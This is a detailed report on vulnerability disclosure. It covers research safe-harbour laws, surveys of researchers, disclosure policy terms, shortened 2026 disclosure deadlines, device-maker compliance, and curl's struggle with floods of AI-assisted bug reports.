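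The draft never became law. The next government promised legal certainty for security research in its coalition agreement, but Rudl (2026) wrote in *Raus aus der Grauzone* in August that the promise was still only a vague statement of intent. That month, the Informatics Society published a white paper asking for a law that makes the finder's intention a central test and punishes the misuse of hacking tools instead of their production. Industry largely supports reform too. The German car makers' association wants it to resume, according to Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«*, and so does the technology trade group Bitkom, in its *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025).

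The British government has accepted a legal defence in principle, and the argument is about how many people it would cover. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the plan in May 2026, based on accounts from people briefed by officials. The defence would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 cybersecurity workers. They would also have to do the tests in person and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.

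The last condition could lower the quality of reports. If Ana had to stop when she suspected that the number in the address could be changed, she could report only a suspicion. Vendors usually want proof, and triage staff close reports they can't reproduce. A law that stops protecting people once they check their findings could therefore lead to more reports but a smaller share of valid ones.

In August, a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to another bill that would require the government to review within 12 months whether good-faith researchers need a legal defence. On 9 December 2026, the government again promised a defence, this time in its National Cyber Action Plan, so that security companies can test organisations' systems without fear of prosecution. Martin notes in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan doesn't define who would qualify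 or what safeguards would apply.

### What companies said when researchers asked permission

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how willing vendors are to give up their legal options. In their study, presented in 2017, two academics and two independent researchers emailed 75 makers of consumer technology, each about one product, and asked for permission to examine it and, if necessary, get around its security. If a company ignored the email, its legal department usually received a letter.

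Of the 75 companies, 36 replied and 15 agreed. Five refused, ten seemed interested but never gave an answer, and the researchers ended the other six exchanges, mostly because the company insisted on a phone call. Of the 15 that agreed, only two set no conditions. Twelve wanted advance warning of the findings, four wanted control over what the researcher published, and two demanded a non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC advises vendors against non-disclosure agreements because they discourage people from reporting.

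Companies gave permission to academics more often than to independent researchers. Academics received it from 13 of 33 companies (39%) and independent researchers from 2 of 20 (10%). These figures exclude unfinished exchanges and companies that may never have received the request. With every company included, the rates are 34% and 5%. The independent researchers were experienced conference speakers, so a student like Ana, with no publications, might do worse. Only four people made the requests, so differences between them as individuals could also explain part of the gap.

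Companies with a public disclosure policy gave permission more often than those without one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the difference arose because academics, who had a higher success rate, contacted 15 of the 18 companies with a policy but only 18 of the 35 without. Even if policies had no effect, we would therefore expect about 34% of the companies with a policy and 25% of the others to give permission.

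The study shows that a finder can't count on getting permission, but it doesn't show how often vendors punish people who report. Refusing to sign a waiver is different from threatening to sue. Some companies may have ignored the request because nobody there had the authority to grant it, and they might have welcomed a report about an actual flaw.

### Why vendors withhold broad promises

The companies that refused gave few reasons. One declined what it called a "blanket request" to waive its rights under the DMCA. A lawyer for another wouldn't recommend giving permission without knowing what influence the company would have over the published report. Many of the companies that agreed worried about their customers, and one told the researcher to use only his own accounts and never touch anyone else's data.

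These worries are reasonable. A tester can accidentally crash a service or copy private records, and the vendor may then have to answer to its customers and a privacy regulator. Some people send a vague description of a flaw and demand money for the details. A vendor that has promised never to sue would have fewer ways to respond. The British government is concerned that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover.

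Researchers reply that the conditions already deal with most of this. Someone who demands money under threat, copies a customer database or takes a service offline has broken the conditions and loses the protection. A safe harbour also doesn't help a criminal who would never have reported the flaw, since the laws in Poland, Belgium and Portugal require prompt notice. Industry representatives told The Record that none of the countries with looser rules had reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. They included Germany among these countries, although German researchers make much the same complaints about their own law.

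Research and crime are hard to tell apart when the conduct looks the same from outside. A thief who notices that the vendor is investigating can send a report and claim to have been doing research all along. Deadlines for reporting and a duty to delete data make this harder but not impossible. The British answer is to accredit people in advance. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objects that this would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Accreditation would also exclude most people who use public reporting channels, including hobbyists and anyone who finds a flaw by accident.

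The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed legal change, argued in a section 1201 proceeding that supporters of the change had shown little evidence that researchers were declining to do good-faith testing. It also argued that almost all software companies already had processes for working with outsiders. The second claim fits poorly with the finding that 15 of the 75 requests led to permission. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed researchers in response to the first claim.

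### How many researchers fear legal action

The most widely cited figure is that 60% of 414 researchers in 51 countries named the threat of legal action as a concern. It comes from *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a 2016 survey organised through NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department.

The survey question was milder than the 60% figure suggests. It asked researchers which reasons for hesitation occur to them when they consider reporting a flaw, and they could tick as many as they liked. When asked what they usually do, 92% said they report to the vendor or through a third party, 4% said they publish without telling the vendor first, and 4% said they tell nobody. Of the 414 respondents, about 248 feared legal action and about 17 usually told nobody. Even if all 17 were among the 248, the other 231 (93%) usually disclosed what they found. The survey's summary says that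 fear of legal action is "not a barrier per se" but may change how people disclose.

These numbers don't measure how many reports are lost. A researcher who usually reports flaws may still have kept quiet about one at a company known for legal threats. The organisers recruited through social media, the press and personal networks, and expected most respondents to have experience of disclosure. Someone who once found a flaw, got scared and never looked for another would be unlikely to take part.

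Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked more directly about behaviour. They invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists, and 110 completed the survey.

| Answer | Share of the 110 |
|---|---|
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target | 38% |
| Had changed or dropped a project out of such fear | about 26% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
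| Had been a defendant in court | just under 2% |

The researchers listed legal concerns with four other reasons for skipping a target, such as a lack of computing equipment, to avoid steering people towards the legal one. Respondents were about one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. But the answers were polarised. Of those who had received a threat, half agreed strongly that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, while 29% disagreed strongly.

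Most of these answers describe research that was never done, rather than findings that were never reported. If a researcher avoids a litigious company and tests another instead, the second company receives the reports the first would have had. A few comments do describe lost reports. One person "sat on a vuln for a decade", another destroyed the notes, and others released their findings anonymously.

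People who work through bounty platforms seem less worried about legal threats. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) reports that only four bounty hunters mentioned safe harbour unprompted when asked what they value in a programme, though hunters rated it as fairly important once it was on a list. They ranked legal threats as the second least important challenge. This may be because many of the programmes they use offer safe harbour, or because people who fear lawsuits don't become bounty hunters.

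### Whether protection changes the number of reports

The experience of US agencies suggests that a legal promise to researchers has little effect if few people see it. Most of the agencies seem to have made the promise before they joined CISA's shared platform, but reports surged only after they joined. The promise may still have mattered, because some of the people who found the agencies through the platform might not have tested their systems without the promise.

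The most direct evidence would be a count of reports before and after a country changed its law, but no such figures seem to be public for Belgium, Portugal or Poland. They would also be easy to misread. Suppose Belgian companies received 100 reports a year directly and the national centre received 20 others. If the law then led the same finders to send copies of all 100 to the centre, its count would rise from 20 to 120, even though nobody had reported any additional flaws.

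In Germany the error could go the other way. Petersen and colleagues write that finders who fear prosecution report through the BSI or the CCC, which receive more reports than they can comfortably handle. A reform that made people feel safe could send these reports straight to vendors, so the BSI's count would fall even if the total stayed the same or rose. Legal fear therefore sometimes leads people to report through an intermediary instead of staying silent. This takes extra time and burdens volunteers.

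One case shows how a legal threat can stop researchers from reporting flaws. Security researcher Lilith Wittmann found a flaw in a campaign app of the CDU, a large German party, that exposed tens of thousands of records. She gave the party time to fix it before going public, but still faced a criminal complaint. The case ended well for her, but the CCC announced that it would no longer report flaws to the CDU. This, too, was only a stated intention, and there is no way to count the reports the party didn't receive.

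Bounty platforms could provide better evidence because they know when each programme added a safe-harbour clause and how many reports it received each month. Researchers could compare programmes that added one with similar programmes that did so a year later. They would have to exclude programmes that changed their scope or rewards at the same time, which may be common when a company's lawyers rewrite a policy. The result would apply mainly to people who already use such platforms. To learn about finders like Ana, a group of vendors could put the same policy on their websites, with the legal promise at the top for a randomly chosen half and in the usual small print for the rest. Every finder would have the same protection, so any difference in reports would come from whether people noticed the promise.

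## What a coordinated disclosure policy says and requires

Besides the legal promise, a vulnerability disclosure policy specifies which systems finders may test, what to send, when to expect an answer and when they may publish. Each of these terms could change who reports and what they send, but hardly anyone has measured their effects separately.

Two international standards describe the process behind such a policy. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, mainly how it receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing a fix and watching for problems afterwards. Few finders will read either standard, but they may well read the policy, so it should be short. One for the fictional Farebox Software could read:

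> 1. Scope: This policy covers our ticket software, our apps and every website and server we run, even if we forgot to list it. We can't authorise tests on our customers' websites, but if you notice a flaw in our software there, please tell us.
> 2. Methods: You may run automated scanners at up to five requests a second. Don't disrupt a service or deceive our staff. Stop as soon as you see other people's data, and keep no copies.
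> 3. Your report: Write to security@farebox.example, under your own name or anonymously. Tell us where the flaw is, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could do with it. You don't need to write a working attack.
> 4. Our reply: A person will answer within two working days and tell you within ten whether we could confirm the flaw. After that we will update you every two weeks. We aim to fix critical flaws within 15 days and others within 60.
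> 5. Credit: We will name you in our advisory if you wish. We don't pay for reports.
> 6. Publication: You may publish 90 days after your report, whether or not we have fixed the flaw. If we need longer, we will ask you and explain why.
> 7. Legal promise: We authorise testing that follows this policy and will not take legal action over it.

### How each clause could change the reports

CERT/CC advises vendors to make the scope as explicit as possible. But an explicit list goes out of date, as the Commerce Department's did, and then excludes the forgotten systems that most need attention. Farebox avoids this problem by including every system it runs.

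A scope clause gives permission to test, but finders may also read it as a list of the reports the vendor wants. If Farebox only said that customers' websites were out of scope, Ana might conclude that nobody wanted a report about the bus receipts. A good exclusion also directs finders to the right place to report the problem. In August 2026 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, published a draft policy for design flaws in its specifications. According to *Policy Pulse*, the draft excludes flaws in products that implement a specification, and it routes reports differently depending on how close the specification is to final.

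The methods clause mostly affects people who rely on automated tools. Farebox allows slow scans, whereas the Commerce Department's contractor banned scanners. Farebox relies on the next clause to filter the results, since raw scanner output rarely shows what an attacker could do.

CERT/CC acknowledges that a vendor may insist on a certain quality of report, but recommends being liberal about what it accepts. The survey in *An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests which details are worth insisting on. It asked 770 contributors to open-source projects to rank the contents of a report, and scored each item from four points for a first place down to one for a fourth.

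| Content of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Enough detail to understand and reproduce the flaw | 2,413 |
| Technical details or demonstration code | 1,417 |
| Impact | 1,241 |
| Possible workarounds | 1,126 |
| Screenshots and similar evidence | 745 |
| A CVE number | 327 |

Each item a policy requires takes the finder time to provide. Requiring a CVE number would turn people away for something the recipients hardly value. Whether to require a working attack is harder to decide, because it makes a report easier to check but excludes customers and students who can describe a flaw but can't write the code to exploit it.

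CERT/CC says reports are commonly acknowledged within 24 to 48 hours. A quick acknowledgement probably encourages a finder's second report more than the first, since a first-time finder can only go by what the policy promises. It also does little to keep finders patient if nothing follows. *Policy Pulse* describes how the security company Adversa AI reported a data-theft flaw to the AI company xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report without giving specifics or a timetable. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August, got no response, and published on 20 August, eleven weeks after its report.

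Credit costs the vendor almost nothing and is worth most to people building a reputation, but it can backfire. In August 2025 the phone maker Oppo offered finders double points and a gift. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, a yearly survey of device makers, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) could find no public cash value for the points and warned that researchers might feel exploited.

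The same survey found 199 device makers with a reporting channel, and six of them had a policy that explicitly ruled out publication. Such a policy gives finders who want public credit a reason to go elsewhere. It also leaves the vendor's description of a flaw unchallenged, even when it is wrong. On 30 June 2026, the software company Citrix described a flaw in one of its products as a memory error that could let an attacker make the product stop working (a denial of service). *Policy Pulse* reports that outside researchers showed on 14 August that an attacker could use the flaw to run any code without logging in. Customers who relied on Citrix's description had therefore given an urgent flaw too low a priority for about six weeks.

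### Why finders set deadlines

A finder can pressure a vendor to fix a vulnerability, though not order it to, by setting a date on which the details will become public. The threat works best if the finder gives every vendor the same deadline and has kept to it before. If the vendor misses the deadline and the finder publishes, much of the harm falls on the vendor's customers.

CERT/CC adopted a 45-day disclosure deadline in 2000, and Google's security staff proposed 60 days for critical flaws in 2010. The 90-day norm comes mostly from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. In January 2015, the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft protested. A month later, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a fix almost ready. Many other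 finders also adopted 90 days. The number is a convention, and repairs can take anywhere from an afternoon to more than 90 days, depending on their complexity.

From 2021, Google Project Zero followed a "90 + 30" rule. Vendors had up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and the team then allowed another 30 days for the patch to reach users before publishing the details (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*).

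### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their disclosure terms in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's new rule in *Policy and Disclosure*, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. Both sets of terms cover the reports the two organisations send about flaws they find in other people's software, not the reports outsiders send to Google or Anthropic.

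| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Deadline | 90 days at once, 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | For reports sent from 1 January 2027, 30 days if severity is high or critical, otherwise 45 (previously 90) |
| Wait after a patch | None | 30 days before full technical details (previously 45) |
| Vendor doesn't reply | Same deadline | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days (previously 30) |
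| Flaw already under attack | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, unchanged |
| Main exceptions | Details already public, vendor asks for publication, rare cases such as some hardware flaws | Software that is hard to update, flaws that require a change to a standard, AI findings that no human has reviewed |

Project Zero's change affects fast and slow vendors differently. Under the old rule, if a vendor released a patch on day 20, the details came out on day 50. Under the new one, they come out on day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. For a vendor that needs 80 days to release a patch, the date moves from day 110 to day 90. In 2028, the details will come out on day 30 for both vendors, 50 days before the slower one's patch.

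Both organisations give AI as the reason. Silvanovich writes that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people find the same one. Attackers can also use the models to work out what a patch repairs, so quickly that withholding the details for another month no longer protects anyone. Project Zero itself now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It can't negotiate with vendors over each one, so it will publish on the set date without first settling whether the flaw is fixed.

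A hypothetical example shows why rediscovery matters. If an attacker has a 2% chance each month of independently finding a flaw, the chance that it stays secret for three months is 0.98³, or 94%. If the monthly chance rises to 20%, the chance that it stays secret is 80% for one month and only 0.8³, or 51%, for three. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising but gives no figure, so outsiders can't check how strong this argument is.

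Publication, however, reveals a flaw to every attacker at once, so a shorter deadline protects users only if it makes vendors repair or contain flaws sooner. The vendors that Project Zero consulted doubted that all of them could do so immediately. They warned that they might fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones with no deadline, and that some vendors might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure speeds up patches, which supports the new policy in general terms, but the finding dates from 2006 and doesn't show that vendors can keep up with a 30-day deadline and many more reports.

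Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because a severe flaw is no more likely to be discovered than a mild one. Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws. This makes sense because the expected harm depends on both the chance of discovery and the damage that follows, but it also lets vendors argue about how severe a flaw is, which Project Zero wants to avoid.

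The change will affect small projects most. Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround where possible and agree on a manageable pace before it sends many findings to one project. It is also giving maintainers another 30 days for older, unpublished reports on high- and critical-severity flaws that have passed its existing 90-day deadline.

A vendor can still ask for 90 days in its policy, as Farebox does, but from February Project Zero will publish after 60. CERT/CC recommends that vendors and finders treat a deadline as the start of a negotiation, but Project Zero has now largely ruled out negotiating. Other finders may copy the shorter deadlines, as many copied the 90-day one.

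### What happens in open-source projects

People often report flaws in open-source software publicly, whatever the standards recommend. Liu and colleagues studied 21,501 CVE entries from 2017 to 2023 that linked to code or discussions on GitHub. They also found that 60% of 8,073 projects with disclosed vulnerabilities had neither a security policy nor a private contact.

About 55% of the vulnerabilities went through coordinated disclosure. In 42% of cases, people discussed the flaw in a public issue report before its official disclosure. This discussion began before the maintainers had written a fix in 38% of cases and after in 4%.

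The researchers inferred the 55% because they couldn't see private emails. They counted a case as coordinated if a fix appeared before the official disclosure and nobody had opened a public issue first. Maintainers probably found some of these flaws themselves, which would make the share of outsiders who reported privately lower than 55%. On the other hand, the sample left out CVE entries with no link to GitHub's code or discussions, and maintainers who handle flaws discreetly may be less likely to provide such links.

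Private reporting didn't always keep a flaw secret until its official disclosure either. In 41% of the coordinated cases, the maintainers' public note on the fix contained words such as "security" or "attack". The median gap between the fix and the official disclosure was 36 days, so an attacker watching the repository could have learned of the flaw about a month before its users did.

In the survey, 81% of contributors preferred coordinated disclosure in principle and 20% supported public discussion before disclosure, though just 3% of the people invited took part. Of those who supported early discussion, 75% wanted the flaw fixed as soon as possible. A finder who has nobody to write to privately may also come to support early public discussion.

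About 64% of vulnerabilities in projects with a security policy followed coordinated disclosure, compared with 50% in projects without one, though projects with a policy also tend to be more active. Liu and colleagues also report that 60% of the flaws discussed early were in projects without a policy. This is only moderately above those projects' share of all the flaws, which the paper's other figures imply was about 52%.

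The policy's content also matters, because a visible policy can increase public reports if it asks for them. GPAC, a multimedia project, asks people to report flaws in its public tracker, and 99% of its vulnerabilities appeared there before disclosure. Of 40 projects that had at least ten vulnerabilities and mostly followed the sequence of public report, fix and disclosure, 27 had a policy.

A disclosure deadline can't produce a fix when nobody maintains the software. About 17% of the vulnerabilities had a public issue report but no fix. The researchers examined 100 of these and found that work on most of the projects had stopped before the disclosure. Publication can still warn people to stop using such software.

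### Laws that require a public channel

Since 29 April 2024, the UK's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023* have required makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as smart doorbells, to tell the public how to report security issues. According to HackerOne's summary, *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act*, makers must publish at least one point of contact in English and say when people will receive an acknowledgement and updates. The rules don't require a legal promise to finders or set a maximum time for repairs.

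The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including most software sold in the EU. It imposes two duties that people often confuse because both involve "reporting vulnerabilities" (text on the legal database EUR-Lex).

| | Report to the authorities | Offer the public a channel |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027 |
| Who reports | The manufacturer | Anyone who finds a flaw |
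| Who receives the report | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The manufacturer |
| What it covers | Flaws that attackers are already using, and severe security incidents | Any vulnerability in the product |
| What the manufacturer must do | Warn within 24 hours, notify within 72 hours and send a final report | Publish a contact and follow a coordinated disclosure policy |

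For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027. Manufacturers file these reports on a website that opened on the day the duty began (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Organisations that support open-source software, which the Act calls stewards, come under the same duty in December 2027.

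Reports on this platform provide little evidence of whether public channels work. A manufacturer may learn of an attack from its own logs, and most flaws that outsiders report privately are not being exploited, so they never reach the authorities. The Act also lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily to a national team or ENISA. ENISA plans to add these reports to the platform in a later phase, which may make it more relevant to finders.

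From December 2027, manufacturers must provide a single point of contact that users can easily identify, which could make it easier to find where to report a vulnerability. They can't offer only a chatbot or other automated tool. The instructions that come with each product must say where to report a vulnerability and where to find the disclosure policy. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities throughout the product's support period, which is normally at least five years.

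A technical standard will fill in the details. At a workshop, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2025) divided vulnerability handling into preparation, receipt, verification, remediation, release and post-release, much like ISO/IEC 30111. Panesar and colleagues criticise the draft standard for accepting a customer service address as a reporting channel, because support staff have often mishandled vulnerability reports. They also found that even experts they consulted confused the Act's two duties. They make the same mistake in one passage of their survey, where they expect basic disclosure requirements in 2026. The duty to have a policy starts in December 2027, as their conclusion correctly implies.

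### How many device makers comply

In 2025, Panesar and colleagues looked for a reporting channel at 491 makers of popular consumer devices worldwide. They found one at 199 (40.5%), up from 35.6% in 2024 and 9.7% in 2018. Only 136 makers (27.7%) also gave the timelines that the UK rules require. The other 355 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not sell in the UK.

Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* surveyed 75 makers of popular devices and found that only 28% lacked an easy-to-find way to report a flaw. This is more favourable than Panesar and colleagues' result, probably because their list includes many obscure brands, some with no website.

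Popular connected-device brands are more likely to have a reporting channel. The researchers also checked the most popular brands at large retailers and counted those with a channel. A brand can appear more than once if several retailers sell it.

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Rest of Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

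The UK's lead is consistent with its law working, and some makers mention the law in their new policies. But the largest rise was in the US, which has no comparable requirement for consumer devices. Foreign laws could explain some of this rise, because a policy published for British customers is available to everyone. Some of the rise also comes from a change in method. The researchers checked 29 brands at Walmart in 2024 but at most 15 in 2025, which would have removed less popular brands.

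A reporting channel can satisfy the law and still be hard to find. Many of the new policies were in the legal section of a website or could be found only through a search engine. Only 34 of the 491 manufacturers used a page at /security, and 44 had a security.txt file. The kitchenware brand Tefal had printed its policy's web address in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. The EU's requirement to put the contact in the instructions will help finders only if manufacturers keep the printed address working for years.

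If makers that adopted a policy because of the UK law shared their report counts from before and after, researchers could see whether reports rose more for makers with an easy-to-find policy page than for makers that hid theirs among their legal notices.

Publishing a reporting channel doesn't guarantee a prompt response. HackerOne's "response efficiency" measures how often a vendor meets the platform's recommended response times. Weber, a barbecue maker that seems to have adopted its policy because of legislation, scored 33%, and the fitness company Peloton scored 11%. Some of the delay may be justified, because hardware flaws can take a long time to investigate and fix.

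## Invalid reports, AI-written reports and the cost of sorting them

A vendor can publish a reporting channel in an afternoon, but its staff then have to check whatever arrives. AI tools have cut the cost of writing vulnerability reports much more than the cost of checking them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, checking them took $128,000 of engineers' time, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one.

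### When an extra report is worth checking

Let p be the chance that a report is valid, B the benefit of learning about the flaw, and c the cost of checking the report. The report is worth checking if

p × B > c, or equivalently p > c/B

Suppose an engineer at Farebox, the fictional ticket-software vendor, costs $100 an hour and needs three hours per report, so c is $300. If learning of a typical flaw is worth $5,000 to Farebox, it breaks even when 300/5,000, or 6%, of reports are valid. If 15% are valid, each report brings an average benefit of $750 for $300 of work, but if only 5% are, the benefit falls to $250 and Farebox loses money.

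For a vendor deciding whether to make its channel more visible, p is the share of the extra reports that are valid, because the vendor would receive the other reports anyway. On CISA's platform, that share was about 14% in an ordinary quarter, so the extra reports were worth checking if learning about a flaw was worth at least seven times the cost of checking a report.

B is much harder to estimate than c. It is the damage from attacks that the report prevents, not all the damage an attacker could do with the flaw, so even a report of a severe flaw has little value if Farebox's developers would have found the flaw themselves a week later. B also varies enormously between flaws, so a vendor that uses an average may undervalue a channel that brings in a report of one disastrous flaw every few years. A report that doesn't describe a vulnerability can still describe an ordinary bug worth fixing.

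### How a flood delays valid reports

The break-even rule works for each report separately, as long as the staff have time for all of them. Suppose Farebox has 30 hours a week for triage, enough for ten reports, and its channel suddenly becomes popular.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 8 | 20 |
| Valid reports received | 2 | 3 |
| Reports checked | 8 | 10 |
| Valid reports confirmed | 2 | 1.5 |
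| Growth of the backlog | 0 | 10 |

Farebox now receives more valid reports than before but confirms fewer. Its staff check reports in order, and only 15% of those they read are valid, so ten checks find 1.5 flaws on average. When staff have more reports than they can check, the number of flaws confirmed is the number of checks multiplied by the valid share, so a fall in that share reduces the number of flaws the vendor learns about. The same fall can be harmless for a vendor with time to spare.

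The delay also grows every week. After ten weeks the backlog holds 100 reports, and a new one waits ten weeks before anyone reads it. A finder who reports a bug after thirteen weeks and allows 90 days will publish before Farebox has opened the report. With the 30-day deadlines that some large finders are adopting, this happens after little more than four weeks.

A quick first look can solve the problem if bad reports are easy to recognise. Suppose an engineer spends 15 minutes on each of the 20 reports, which takes five hours, and correctly throws out 12. The other eight take 24 hours, so the total is 29 of the 30 available hours, and Farebox confirms all three valid reports. If the bad reports look as good as the valid ones, the engineer can't throw any out in 15 minutes, and the first look only adds to the work.

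### How curl lost its bounty

Daniel Stenberg, whose slides contain the $315 example, leads the development of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. In April 2019 the project began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, with money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software. By January 2026, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, an average of more than $1,100 per vulnerability. For most of those years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability.

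In 2025 the share fell below 5%. In September of that year, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that three or four reports were arriving each week. The programme had received almost 600 in its first six years or so, or fewer than two a week. Seven experienced maintainers shared the triage. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually occupied more than one of them.

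Some of the bad reports were "AI slop", or worthless AI-generated text. One example in Stenberg's slides described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included invented output from a debugging tool. According to slides by GitHub, about 20% of the reports curl received in mid-2025 were slop and about 5% were legitimate. The remaining three quarters were wrong in less obvious ways, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who submitted them too.

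AI tools also led to valid reports. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week* (13 December 2025), Stenberg wrote that people had used them to find all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The next issue (20 December 2025) listed twelve submissions on HackerOne, none confirmed, along with a stream of good reports, some sent by email. HackerOne's figures alone would therefore have made outside reporting to curl look worse than it was.

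Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws. He expected the best finders to keep reporting without money. To make the change obvious, the project also left HackerOne and asked people to use GitHub's private reporting button. *Daniel's week* (12 February 2026) described fewer reports, though the new inbox had already received some slop. The inbox had also received a report of a real flaw that had been in the code for more than two decades.

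GitHub's system did not suit curl well. It emailed the full text of each secret report to the team, and it gave the maintainers no way to publish invalid reports, label slop or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. On 1 March, curl went back to taking reports on HackerOne, still without rewards. Stenberg wondered whether the move would bring the slop back.

Reports came back in much larger numbers. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that volume was about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. By then, almost every finder used AI to some extent. The table combines his figures from several posts, and its last column is the product of the first two.

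| | Reports per week | Confirmed share | Confirmed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5–2 | 15–16% | about 0.3 |
| 2025 | 3–4 | under 5% | 0.2 at most |
| Spring 2026 | about 7 | 15–16% | about 1.1 |

Curl's report volume roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the extra reports revealed no additional vulnerabilities. It doubled again between 2025 and spring 2026, and roughly a quarter of those extra reports were valid. Under the break-even rule, the first increase added sorting work without any benefit, but the second was probably well worth the work for curl's users.

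A report that might be true takes maintainers longer to deal with than one that is obviously false. On 14 May, the project received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to *Daniel's week* (18 May 2026). Later that month, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his working days on reports, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

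### A month without reports, then reports in public

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In a notice on its HackerOne page, the project asked finders to come back in August, and nearly everyone complied. Stenberg remembered only one report that month, which someone sent to his private address and he ignored. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. Paying customers kept their support, and no worried company bought a contract to get the same support.

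The flaws remained despite the pause. By 9 October, 24 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for one release cycle (*Daniel's week*, 9 October 2026). Later that month, about ten new reports a day arrived for most of a week (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026), some 20 times the rate of September 2025.

In response, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October finders should report flaws of low or medium severity in curl's public issue tracker. Reports of high and critical flaws stay private. He doesn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it. The change lets attackers read about minor flaws before a release fixes them, a drawback he accepts. He had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but a finder can appeal to the organisations behind the CVE catalogue, which may then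 list the flaw anyway.

The new rule will also distort statistics. If someone reports a real but minor flaw on HackerOne, curl asks them to resubmit it on GitHub and closes the original as "informative". Researchers who count informative reports as invalid, as Zheng and colleagues did, would then count a real vulnerability as an invalid report.

In late October curl also joined a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. On 5 November the maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, most of them low severity. Stenberg gave the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

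| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The share of valid vulnerabilities was slightly lower among these findings than among the ordinary reports of 2026, but 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real problem of some kind. Among ordinary reports earlier in the year, about 58% did (about 43% described a bug that was not a vulnerability, and roughly 15% a vulnerability). Which source looks better depends on where a vendor draws the line between a bug and a vulnerability. The curl team had just moved that line by raising its requirements for the lowest severity level.

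By mid-November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The 81 include flaws from every source, so the two numbers are not quite comparable. Most of the 81 were minor, and only one high-severity flaw appeared among curl's published vulnerabilities between late 2023 and October 2026.

### Three changes in three months

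Any of three changes could have raised the share of valid reports that curl received. The project ended rewards on 31 January, changed its reporting channel on 1 February and changed it back on 1 March, and around March AI tools became good enough to produce mostly accurate reports. Its experience therefore doesn't prove that ending rewards gets rid of bad reports.

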